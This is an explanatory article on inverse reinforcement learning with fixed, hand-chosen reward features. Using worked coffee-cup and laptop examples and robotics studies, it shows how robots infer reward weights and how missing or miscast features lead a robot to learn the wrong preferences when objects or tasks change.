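# Fixed reward features in inverse reinforcement learning and what happens when tasks or environments change

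## How inverse reinforcement learning describes what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from what the person does. A robot observes someone carrying out a task and infers a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to situations the person prefers. The robot then plans its behaviour to maximise that reward, including in situations the person never demonstrated. In most of these methods, an engineer first picks a short list of measurable quantities, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. The robot learns only how much each quantity counts, and the list usually stays fixed.

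Shek, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, describe a factory where a fixed list of reward features becomes a problem. A robot carries printed items from a 3D printer to a bin for cleaning. Then the manufacturing process changes, and the robot has to hold each item upright in a scanner before dropping it in the bin. The quickest way for an operator to communicate this is to drag the arm to the scanner, keep the item upright there for a few seconds and guide the arm on to the bin. If the robot's reward consists only of path length, distance to the bin and tilt of the item, this correction is very hard to interpret correctly, because none of those features refers to a scanner. The example is an illustration from the paper's introduction, not an experiment. Shek and colleagues also built a method for such situations, Object Preference Adaptation, which ties each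 correction to a particular object.

### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a description of everything relevant at one moment. For the factory robot, it would include the angles of the arm's joints, the position and orientation of the item, and the location of the bin. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as a small movement of the arm. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, from printer to bin. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state the robot might be in.

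Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for the reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. The behaviour usually comes as *demonstrations*, trajectories the person supplies as examples of doing the task well. It can also come as *corrections*, where the person uses a push or a sentence to change what the robot is doing. Part of a corrected trajectory is a bad example, since the robot was doing something wrong when the person stepped in. Shek and colleagues therefore treat the push as evidence about how the behaviour should change.

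A reward can be hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver has to weigh following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and many other factors. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify a reward for "driving well". They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, make the same point about acrobatic robots, whose movements are easier to demonstrate than to score.

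The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. *Behaviour cloning* treats each demonstration as a set of labelled examples (in this state, the person took this action) and fits a policy to them directly, without using a reward. Its weakness is in states the person never visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may encode that the expert turned right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. A robot that has learned a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a sensible route through streets that weren't in any demonstration.

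Abbeel and Ng compared copying an expert with inferring the expert's reward in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells. One program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. Their method inferred a reward and planned with it, and came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying program needed. They relied on a view common in reinforcement learning, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability is the property that matters for the factory, because people infer a reward expecting it to still apply when circumstances change.

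### The weighted sum

Nearly all the early methods, and many recent ones, write the reward of a state *s* as

R(s) = θ · φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Each φᵢ is a *feature*, or basis function, which turns a state into a number. Each θᵢ is a *weight*, which sets how strongly that feature affects the reward and in which direction. There are k features.

Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee across a table. Let φ₁ be the distance the cup has moved since the previous time step, φ₂ its height above the table, and φ₃ its tilt away from upright. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ would normally all be negative, because a longer path wastes time, a cup dropped from higher up makes more mess, and a tilted cup spills. If the person minds spills far more than delay, θ₃ is large and negative and θ₁ is close to zero.

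A whole trajectory, written τ, earns the sum of the rewards of its states. Because the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the sum:

R(τ) = Σₜ θ · φ(sₜ) = θ · Σₜ φ(sₜ) = θ · Φ(τ)

Here Φ(τ) is the list of *feature counts*. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for the sum of each feature's values along the trajectory. For the cup, the first count is the length of the path, and the other two are height and tilt, each summed over all the time steps.

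Suppose the weights for a full cup are −1 for path length in metres, −0.5 for summed height in metres and −0.1 for summed tilt in degrees. For an empty cup, the weight on tilt is 0 and the others are unchanged.

| Route | Path length | Summed height | Summed tilt | Reward, full cup | Reward, empty cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, cup tips on the way | 0.8 | 3.0 | 20 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| Longer, cup stays level | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2 | −2.9 | −2.7 |

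The person prefers the longer route when the cup is full and the direct route when it is empty. Emptying the cup changed what the person wanted, and a new weight was enough to express that change.

One drawback of the formula is that two trajectories with equal feature counts get equal rewards, whatever the weights are.

### Why the field adopted this form

Audiffren and colleagues credit Stuart Russell with the first formal definition of the inverse reinforcement learning problem, in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, and some of the rewards in it are useless. If every state has the same reward, such as zero, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

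The all-zero reward is easy to spot and rule out, but other rewards in the set are harder to reject because they look reasonable. If the person always slides the cup along the table, low and level, then a reward for keeping the cup low fits the demonstrations, and so does a reward for keeping it level. On an empty table the robot behaves the same under both, so the ambiguity does little harm as long as nothing changes. If a pile of books is in the way, the robot goes round it under the first reward but may lift the level cup over it under the second. More demonstrations of the same kind will not show which reward is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) states that the demonstrations leave a set of equally plausible rewards, and that these lead to different optimal policies in a new environment.

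Describing the reward with a short list of features does much to narrow the set of rewards that could explain a demonstration. Ng and Russell use a weighted sum of features to handle state spaces that may be infinite, where nobody could write a separate reward for each state. Features also greatly reduce the number of unknowns in finite problems. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 cells, so a separate reward for each would mean 16,384 unknown numbers. They divided the grid into 64 square regions with one feature each, which leaves 64 unknowns. Anything learned from a demonstration about one cell then applies to all 256 cells in its region.

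The weighted sum still leaves some ambiguity. Setting all the weights to zero gives the all-zero reward again, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, so every method needs another rule for choosing among the weights that fit. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separated the observed policy as much as possible from its competitors. The weighted sum also depends on good features. According to *Basis for Intentions* (2022), the early work relied on hand-engineered features known to be relevant to the reward. Much of the narrowing therefore came from what the engineer already knew about the task.

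With few unknowns, a few demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method performs within ε of the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The required number grows slightly faster than the number of features k. The size of the state space does not appear in the formula at all. As a practical estimate the formula is hopeless: with 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it asks for nearly two million demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's own driving simulator had 15 features, five for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane, and a single two-minute drive was enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, among them one that consisted of hitting as many cars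 as possible. (They judged the likeness by eye and by comparing feature counts, since no true reward existed to score against.) The grid experiment supports the general trend better than the formula does. When they told the program in advance which of the 64 regions carried any reward, it needed fewer demonstrations.

The robot can also do well without finding the right weights. If its average feature counts, with later steps discounted, come within a distance ε of the person's, then its total reward comes within ε of the person's for every set of weights of length at most 1, including the true weights, which nobody knows. This strong guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that the person's wishes are some weighted sum of the listed features.

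The last reason is that fixed features can make the weights easier to compute. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) showed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that finding the weights with their method is a convex problem when each action has only one possible outcome. In a convex problem, a search that keeps improving the fit cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Shek and colleagues give convexity as an advantage of pre-specified features in general, provided that the measure of error is convex. The search for good features has no similar guarantee, which is one reason engineers kept choosing them by hand.

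In the October 2026 version of their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues still begin their account of the standard algorithms by assuming that the true reward is a linear combination of features.

### Linear, known and fixed

The formula R(s) = θ · φ(s) tends to come with three assumptions, and people often mistake criticism of one for criticism of another.

Linearity is the mildest assumption because it restricts only how features combine, not the features themselves. A feature can be nonlinear, such as the square of a distance, or a function that equals 1 within ten centimetres of a laptop and 0 elsewhere. If tilt matters only when the cup is full, no weighted sum of tilt and fullness can express that, but an engineer can add their product as another feature. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, the weighted sum can represent any reward. However,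 a demonstration in one state would then give no information about the reward in any other, so the benefit of using features would be lost.

The features are *known* in the sense that someone gives them to the learner before it sees any behaviour. They need not all be relevant. In the grid experiment, each region had a nine-in-ten chance of carrying no reward, and the program had to infer which regions mattered. A reward can also be linear in features that nobody supplied, if the software constructs them from data. Abbeel and Ng left how to construct features automatically as an open problem.

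The features are *fixed* if the list stays the same when the task or environment changes. A hand-written list isn't necessarily fixed, since an engineer can revise it, and software can learn features from data and then keep them fixed permanently.

Fixed features are often adequate. Shek and colleagues give holding a coffee cup upright as a case where the features are known and unchanging, and contrast it with households, where things change quickly. Fixed features also worked on a larger scale in Ziebart and colleagues' study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and learned one set of weights for trips to all destinations. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared on average 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a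 prediction based on travel time alone. The destination changed from trip to trip, but the same features still described the roads. They would not have captured a new toll on one of the bridges, because none of them measures price.

The factory robot is in the same position as the drivers after the toll. Its list of features may have been complete when the job was to carry items from the printer to the bin. But suppose that in one trajectory the robot stops for three seconds under the scanner with the item upright, and in another it makes the same stop somewhere else, at the same distance from the bin and on a path of the same length. The operator cares a great deal about the difference, but path length, distance to the bin and tilt add up to the same counts in both trajectories, so both receive the same reward under any weights. The scanner is a *missing feature*, something the person cares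 about that no combination of the learner's features can express. More demonstrations would improve the robot's estimate of its three weights, but the two trajectories would still receive equal rewards.

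## How the weights are learned when the features are fixed

When the list of features is complete, a robot only has to learn one number per feature, called its weight. It needs examples of the person's behaviour and a planner, a program that finds the best trajectory for any set of weights. Methods differ in the kind of behaviour they accept and in how they choose among weights that fit that behaviour equally well.

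Suppose a robot can carry a cup across a table along one of three paths. The reward is −w₁ · length − w₂ · height, where length and height are the path's feature counts in arbitrary units. People demonstrate the task ten times:

| Path | Length | Height | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The demonstrations have an average length of 5.1 and an average height of 1.2.

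### Matching feature expectations

Since a robot only has to match the person's average feature counts to do as well as the person, Abbeel and Ng use weights mainly as a tool for finding good behaviour. They call a policy's average counts, with later steps discounted, its *feature expectations*. Their procedure takes in demonstrations, a list of features and a model of how actions change the state, and it builds up a collection of policies:

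1. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations.
2. Start the collection with any policy, and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the person's averages beat every policy in the collection by the widest margin. (The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, since otherwise larger weights would always widen the margin.)
4. Stop if the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.
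5. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 3.

Suppose the first policy in the example always takes path C. The person's paths are on average much shorter than C and slightly higher, so the weights w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = −0.10 give the widest margin. The best path under these weights is A, which is far higher than the person's average. The weights that best separate the person's average from both A and C are w₁ = 0.55 and w₂ = 0.83, which make B the best path. Once B is added to the collection, no weights leave any margin, so the procedure stops.

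The algorithm returns the whole collection of policies, so an engineer can inspect them and pick one, or the robot can mix them. If the robot chooses path A, B or C at random before each run, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, its average counts exactly match the person's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and they noted that the performance guarantee weakens gradually if the features miss part of the reward. For each of their simulated driving styles, they ran 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection.

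### Maximum entropy

Equal averages can hide different behaviour. Suppose there were also a path D, with length 6 and height 1. Taking B seven times, D twice and A once would again give averages of 5.1 and 1.2, although nobody in the demonstrations took D. Ziebart and colleagues objected that feature matching has no rule for choosing between such mixtures. Their own rule is to take the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability as evenly as the averages allow. This leads to a formula for the probability of each trajectory:

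P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ · Φ) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. When this distribution is used to describe people, it is called the *noisily rational model*, in which a person usually picks a good trajectory but sometimes a worse one.

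The procedure takes in demonstrations and produces a single set of weights, along with a probability for every trajectory. It looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood:

L(θ) = Σᵢ log P(τᵢ | θ) = Σᵢ [θ · Φ(τᵢ) − log Z(θ)]

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count that the model predicts. With m demonstrations, whose average count is Φ̄, the gradient is therefore

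∇L(θ) / m = Φ̄ − Σ_τ P(τ | θ) Φ(τ)

or demonstrated minus expected feature counts. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the model predicts, the weight of that feature goes up, and if they contain less, it goes down. Learning stops when the two sides agree. The robot's average counts then match the person's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here as well.

With three paths, the weights can come straight from the choice ratios. Z cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the logarithm of the ratio between two choices equals the difference between their rewards. People chose B eight times as often as C, which has the same height:

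ln 8 = R(B) − R(C) = (7 − 5)w₁ = 2w₁, so w₁ = ½ ln 8 ≈ 1.04

They also chose B eight times as often as A, which is one unit shorter and two units higher:

ln 8 = R(B) − R(A) = −w₁ + 2w₂, so w₂ = ¾ ln 8 ≈ 1.56

Under these weights, A and C each have a reward of −8.84 and B has −6.76. B's reward is higher by 2.08, which is ln 8, so the model gives B a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, as in the demonstrations.

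A computer would reach the same answer by following the gradient. With both weights at zero, the three paths are equally likely, so the expected length is 5.33 and the expected height is 1.67. The demonstrated paths are, on average, shorter by 0.23 and lower by 0.47. Both features enter this reward with a minus sign, so a step of size 1 raises w₁ to 0.23 and w₂ to 0.47. That one step raises the predicted share of B from 33% to 47%.

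The final weights have the same ratio, 2 to 3, as the last pair that feature matching produced, because people chose A and C equally often. The ratio describes how people trade length against height, and the size of the weights now describes how consistently people act on that trade-off. If people had chosen B 98 times in a hundred and A and C once each, both weights would be 2.2 times as large. Many papers represent consistency separately, as a *rationality coefficient* β that multiplies the reward in the exponent. With β near 0, the learner treats people's choices as nearly random. Researchers can estimate only the product of β and the weights from choices alone, so they have to set β in advance or make another assumption to estimate it.

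Because a city has too many routes to list, Ziebart and colleagues work with states instead. For every state, a backward pass from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from there, and these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass from the start computes how often each state is visited under the model. Multiplying those frequencies by the states' features gives the expected feature counts for the gradient.

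The maximum entropy model also compares whole routes, whereas some earlier probabilistic models compared one action at a time. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin on the same road. An action-based model splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the route that starts on its own road gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, it matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 50% for an action-based model and 43% for a prediction based on travel time.

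When actions have uncertain outcomes, the original method relies on an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles them directly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) described it as the most popular formulation in the field in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Learning from a push

When a person pushes a conventional robot arm to correct one thing about its motion, the arm yields and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead used each push to change the weights during the task.

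A push acts at one moment, but the features describe a whole trajectory. The robot therefore first estimates the trajectory the person has in mind, by bending its own plan smoothly around the pushed point. It compares the feature counts of the bent trajectory τ_H with those of its plan τ_R and updates the weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R))

Here α is the step size. The robot then replans with the new weights, and it repeats this cycle at every time step while the person pushes. The inputs are the features, the starting weights and the force of the push, and the outputs are the new weights and a new plan.

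The update is much like the maximum entropy gradient, but it uses the robot's plan in place of the average over all trajectories. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it from the noisily rational model by adding a penalty for the person's effort and approximating Z around the robot's current plan. They also assumed that the true weights are probably close to the starting weights, which limits how far a single push can move the estimated weights.

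Suppose the robot in the example starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.2. The rewards are −4.6 for A, −5.2 for B and −7.2 for C, so it plans to take A. The person pushes the arm down, and the bent trajectory has the same counts as B, which is one unit longer and two units lower than A. With α = 0.2, w₁ falls to 0.8 and w₂ rises to 0.6. The rewards become −5.0 for A, −4.6 for B and −6.2 for C, so the robot switches to B after one push.

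Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real arm that carried a cup. The robot started with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. People used less force and spent less time pushing than with a conventional arm, and the cup stayed closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the conventional arm, but they didn't find the robot any more predictable. This was an easy test of the features because each task used only two, the researchers chose both, and a single weight was enough to describe the correct behaviour.

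With more features, the robot can learn something from a push that the person didn't mean. Any push from A to B makes the path longer, whatever the person thinks about length, so in the example w₁ fell from 1 to 0.8, as if the person minded long paths less. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that changes one weight at a time. The robot assumes that each push is meant to correct a single feature, picks the feature whose count changed most and updates only that weight. The features need comparable scales for this comparison to be meaningful. Height changed most in the example, so w₂ rises to 0.6 and w₁ stays at 1. The robot still switches to B, whose reward is now −5.6 against −5.8 for A.

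Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. When the simulated person pushed exactly as intended, the rules performed equally well. When the person pushed noisily and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, they had to correct the robot on an average of 3.56 time steps with the one-weight rule and 5.24 with the rule that updated every weight.

In their study with 12 people, the one-weight rule learned more accurate weights when the cup's tilt and height both started out wrong. When only the height was wrong, the rule was better at leaving the tilt alone but worse at learning the height. In both cases, people pushed for about as long and as hard under either rule. The one-weight rule therefore seems most useful when several weights are wrong at once.

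### What the right features make possible

With the right features, a robot can learn from very little data. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot changed its behaviour within a single 15-second movement. Different kinds of evidence are also easy to combine. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that when the features are known, demonstrations, corrections and rankings all give information about the same few weights, so a learner can multiply their likelihoods.

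Mehta and Losey also ran an experiment that helps show how much the weighted sum itself contributes. Simulated teachers gave a real robot arm one demonstration and 19 corrections on each of three tasks. Two learners used a weighted sum of features, while a third, a neural network, received the same features as inputs but had to learn how to combine them. The network started out worse. By the end it had caught up at staying close to the table, but it was still worse than one of the weighted-sum learners at avoiding a laptop and worse than both at keeping a cup upright.

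The advantage looks less dependable in another of their simulations, where a network with no features did about as well after six inputs as a weighted-sum learner that had every relevant feature.

People can also interpret the weights. Abbeel and Ng's method gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for a driver who avoided other cars and 0.234 for one who aimed at them. Another driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, and so also hit other cars. For this driver, the weight on collisions was only 0.009, while the weight on the middle lane was 0.813, which correctly suggests that the collisions were a side effect. Abbeel and Ng's theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will make sense like this. Ziebart and colleagues converted their taxi drivers' weights into seconds and found, for instance, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment.

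The weights also apply to layouts that nobody has demonstrated. Suppose the table in the example is rearranged so that the only paths left have counts of (6, 2) and (8, 1). With w₁ = 1.04 and w₂ = 1.56, their rewards are −9.36 and −9.88, so the model predicts that people will take the shorter, higher path about 63% of the time. Losey and colleagues give a similar example, in which pushing the robot away from one obstacle also makes it keep its distance from another further along.

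Even with the right features, the demonstrations may not determine the weights. If A and B had been the only paths, the choices would give only one equation, −w₁ + 2w₂ = ln 8. Then w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.04 would fit as well as w₁ = 1.04 and w₂ = 1.56. Adding path C determines both weights because C differs from B only in length.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the reward as a weighted sum of four known features: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and how upright a cup is. Someone concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at varying distances. These demonstrations don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Their method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then names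 one of these features and asks for more demonstrations.

In their test with 12 people and a real robot arm, the researchers measured normalized reward. This is the true reward of the learned behaviour on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Extra demonstrations raised it by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature and lowered it by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations. The gain is small, and the researchers ensured that the robot always named the correct feature.

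Merker and colleagues' robot could ask about the laptop because its feature list already included distance to the laptop. Each of these methods converts the person's behaviour into feature counts before learning begins, then updates only the weights. If a laptop appeared under path B and people switched to C, a robot that counts only length and height would have to account for the switch by changing w₁ and w₂.

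## How a new object or a changed task misleads the learner

Suppose someone leaves a laptop on the table, under paths A and B. People don't want coffee carried over it, so the true reward gains a third term, −w₃ for any path over the laptop, with w₃ = 2 ln 8 ≈ 4.16. They care about length and height as much as before.

| Path | Length | Height | Over the laptop | True reward, clear table | True reward, laptop present |
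|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | yes | −8.84 | −13.00 |
| B | 5 | 1 | yes | −6.76 | −10.92 |
| C | 7 | 1 | no | −8.84 | −8.84 |

C's reward is now ln 8 higher than B's, and B's is still ln 8 higher than A's. People therefore choose C, B and A in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1, so they take the detour 88% of the time.

The robot's reward still has only two features, length and height, and the laptop changed neither. If the robot keeps its old weights, it still predicts that people will choose B 80% of the time and carries the coffee over the laptop.

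Suppose the robot learns new weights from the new choices instead. The same two equations as before give

R(B) − R(C) = 2w₁ = −ln 8, so w₁ ≈ −1.04

R(B) − R(A) = −w₁ + 2w₂ = ln 8, so w₂ ≈ 0.52

The weight on length has changed sign, and because the reward contains −w₁ · length, the robot now treats a longer path as better in itself. A poor fit isn't the cause, since these weights reproduce the ratio 64 : 8 : 1 exactly. People who really had come to enjoy long paths could have made the same choices. The mistake becomes visible only when someone takes the laptop away. The robot then expects people to take the detour 88% of the time, but they go back to taking it 10% of the time.

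Learning from both scenes together doesn't solve the problem. Each path has the same length and height whether or not the laptop is there, so the robot has to make the same prediction in both scenes. With equal numbers of choices from each, the best it can do is match the average, which is 6% for A, 45% for B and 49% for C. The weights are then w₁ ≈ −0.04 and w₂ ≈ 1.02. The robot is almost indifferent between B and C in both scenes, although people strongly prefer one of them in each.

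More data of this kind concentrates the robot's estimate of w₁ around the wrong value, −0.04, when the true value is 1.04. The standard error is about 0.07 with 100 choices, half from each scene, and about 0.007 with 10,000.

Now add a third feature that equals 1 for a path over the laptop and 0 for any other path. The choices on the clear table give w₁ ≈ 1.04 and w₂ ≈ 1.56, as they did originally. The choices with the laptop present give

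R(C) − R(B) = w₃ − 2w₁ = ln 8, so w₃ = 2 ln 8 ≈ 4.16

and the robot has recovered all three weights.

| Learner | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Predicted share of C, clear table | Predicted share of C, laptop present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, old weights | 1.04 | 1.56 | none | 10% | 10% |
| Two features, laptop scene only | −1.04 | 0.52 | none | 88% | 88% |
| Two features, both scenes | −0.04 | 1.02 | none | 49% | 49% |
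| Three features, both scenes | 1.04 | 1.56 | 4.16 | 10% | 88% |

The robot needs both the third feature, which represents the laptop, and the clear-table choices, which show what people do when the laptop isn't there. In the laptop scene alone, w₁ = −1.04, w₂ = 0.52 and w₃ = 0 fit the choices just as well as the true weights.

### Wrong attribution to known features

The robot changed its weight on length because length distinguished C from B. If the only way around the laptop had been a higher path instead of a longer one, the weight on height would have changed instead. In general, fitting the weights finds the combination of listed features that best approximates the missing one on the paths people took. That approximation may fail when the paths change.

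In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested a real robot arm whose reward had features for speed, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to the table while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies, but no feature measured the cup's distance from the person. From one starting position, some demonstrations also happened to stay well clear of the laptop. Given one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop while keeping the cup away from themselves, and their demonstrations didn't point clearly to any of the robot's features.

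Corrections can cause the same mistake during a task. In another example from the paper, the robot's reward included only distance to the table, and a person kept pushing the arm to hold a cup upright. The pushes gave no information about the table, but they changed the arm's distance from it, so the robot changed the weight on that feature and its path began to oscillate.

Bobu and colleagues then compared two robots in a study with 12 people. One learned fully from every push, and the other learned less from pushes that its features explained badly. The robots did about equally well when their features included the one people were correcting. When that feature was missing, the robot that learned fully from every push ended up significantly further from the desired behaviour, and people reported more often that it had changed things they didn't want changed.

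The factory robot that Shek and colleagues describe would have similar trouble with its new scanner. When a person drags the arm to the scanner, the path gets longer and the item takes longer to reach the bin. Under the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, the robot would reduce its penalties on path length and distance to the bin. It might then take a roundabout route to the bin and still not stop at the scanner.

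A learner with a more flexible reward function can still credit the wrong features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural networks on pairs of simulated trajectories, each labelled with the better of the two. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The resulting robot succeeded in 97% of runs when the network could observe everything that affected the true reward, but in only 4% when the researchers hid the information about the food. The network then put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and some on a joint angle and on parts of the robot's action that had nothing to do with the true reward. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

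The same experiment included a robot that trained directly on the true reward, also without information about the food, and it succeeded in 99% of runs. The robot could therefore do the task without observing the food, but the network needed that information to learn what the task was.

### When the feature set is at fault

A missing feature is only one reason a learned reward can fail in a new situation. If no weights on the listed features would reproduce the person's choices in every scene the robot will meet, the feature set is inadequate, and demonstrations can't correct that while the features stay fixed. If such weights exist but the demonstrations don't single them out, the problem is the data, and different demonstrations would help.

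A feature set can fail because a feature refers to one object when the person meant a whole class. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to keep coffee away from a laptop. The person wants the robot to keep liquids away from anything water could damage, but the robot learns only to avoid laptops. A feature for distance to the laptop works as long as the laptop is the only such object. When a phone appears on the table, no weight on that feature will keep the coffee away from the phone.

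*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) calls this incorrect abstraction, because the robot tracks something relevant at the wrong level of generality. Unlike with the missing scanner, the old feature is partly right, so an engineer can broaden it without starting again.

Even when a feature refers to the right object, its importance can depend on the circumstances. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a stove when it is off but has to keep its distance when the stove is hot. With one fixed weight on distance to the stove, the robot either takes unnecessary detours round a cold stove or passes too close to a hot one. Averaging the weights suited to the hot and cold stove may produce a weight that is wrong for both.

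Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that the person's underlying preference for safety over efficiency stays the same. The stove's heat changes only how much distance matters for safety. Many methods would treat the hot stove as a new task and learn a new reward from scratch, discarding what the robot had already learned about the person. As with tilt and fullness, an engineer could instead add the product of closeness and temperature as a feature, but only if the robot can measure temperature and the engineer thought of the combination beforehand.

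Some changed tasks require only new weights, as when emptying the coffee cup called for a new weight on tilt. Refitting the weights is the wrong response to the laptop, but the robot can't tell from the laptop scene alone which kind of change has happened, because the refitted weights match people's choices exactly in either case.

### When the data are at fault

Sometimes the list of features includes the right one, but its value never varied while the robot was learning. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues study a simulated robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. An engineer writes a reward for the training grid, and the robot treats that reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. The training grid contains no lava, but the grid where the robot later works does. Even if the reward has a feature for lava, its value is 0 everywhere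 in training, so every weight on lava leads to the same training behaviour. The engineer's reward then gives no information about whether lava is harmless or deadly.

The same difficulty arises with demonstrations. If the robot in the three-path example had a laptop feature but had only seen demonstrations on a clear table, the feature's weight, w₃, could take any value. A few demonstrated choices with a laptop present would settle it.

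In other cases, two features vary, but always together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot two sensors that both identified the terrain correctly in training, so a reward based on either one led to the same behaviour. In the later grid, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor headed for the lava.

Tien and colleagues found a less artificial example in their feeding task. Nearly all the trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. As the spoon approaches from that side, its distance to the mouth and the signed difference between the two positions both decrease. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, so it gave its highest rewards to a spoon behind the person's head. A few trajectories that went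 past the mouth, labelled as worse, would have been more useful than many more from the front, which would have left the two measurements just as hard to separate.

A weight can also stay uncertain even when its feature varies freely, for example when someone concentrates on keeping a cup level and pays no attention to the laptop. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, which is near 0 for features the person ignores.

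When the data are at fault, a robot can at least be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew many sets of weights that were compatible with the engineer's reward and had the robot plan for the worst of them. It mostly avoided the lava, because some of those weights made lava very bad. (The drawback, as they note, is that such a robot also avoids new things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.)

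That caution depends on the features responding to lava in some way. In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no lava feature but received 50 raw measurements of each cell, and lava produced unusual readings. When the reward was based directly on those readings, the cautious robot still did well at avoiding lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target before the reward was calculated. The classifier could label a lava cell as the target, which removed any sign that the cell was unfamiliar.

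### Why a longer list is not a cure

It is hard to prevent missing features by listing everything a person might care about and letting the learner give most of it a weight of zero, partly because the list gets so long. A kitchen with 50 objects needs 50 features just for the robot's distance to each. If it also matters what the robot is carrying, because coffee near a laptop is worse than a napkin near a laptop, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs of a carried object and a nearby one. People also care about classes such as electronics or fragile things, and 50 objects can form more than a thousand trillion groups. None of these features covers an object bought later.

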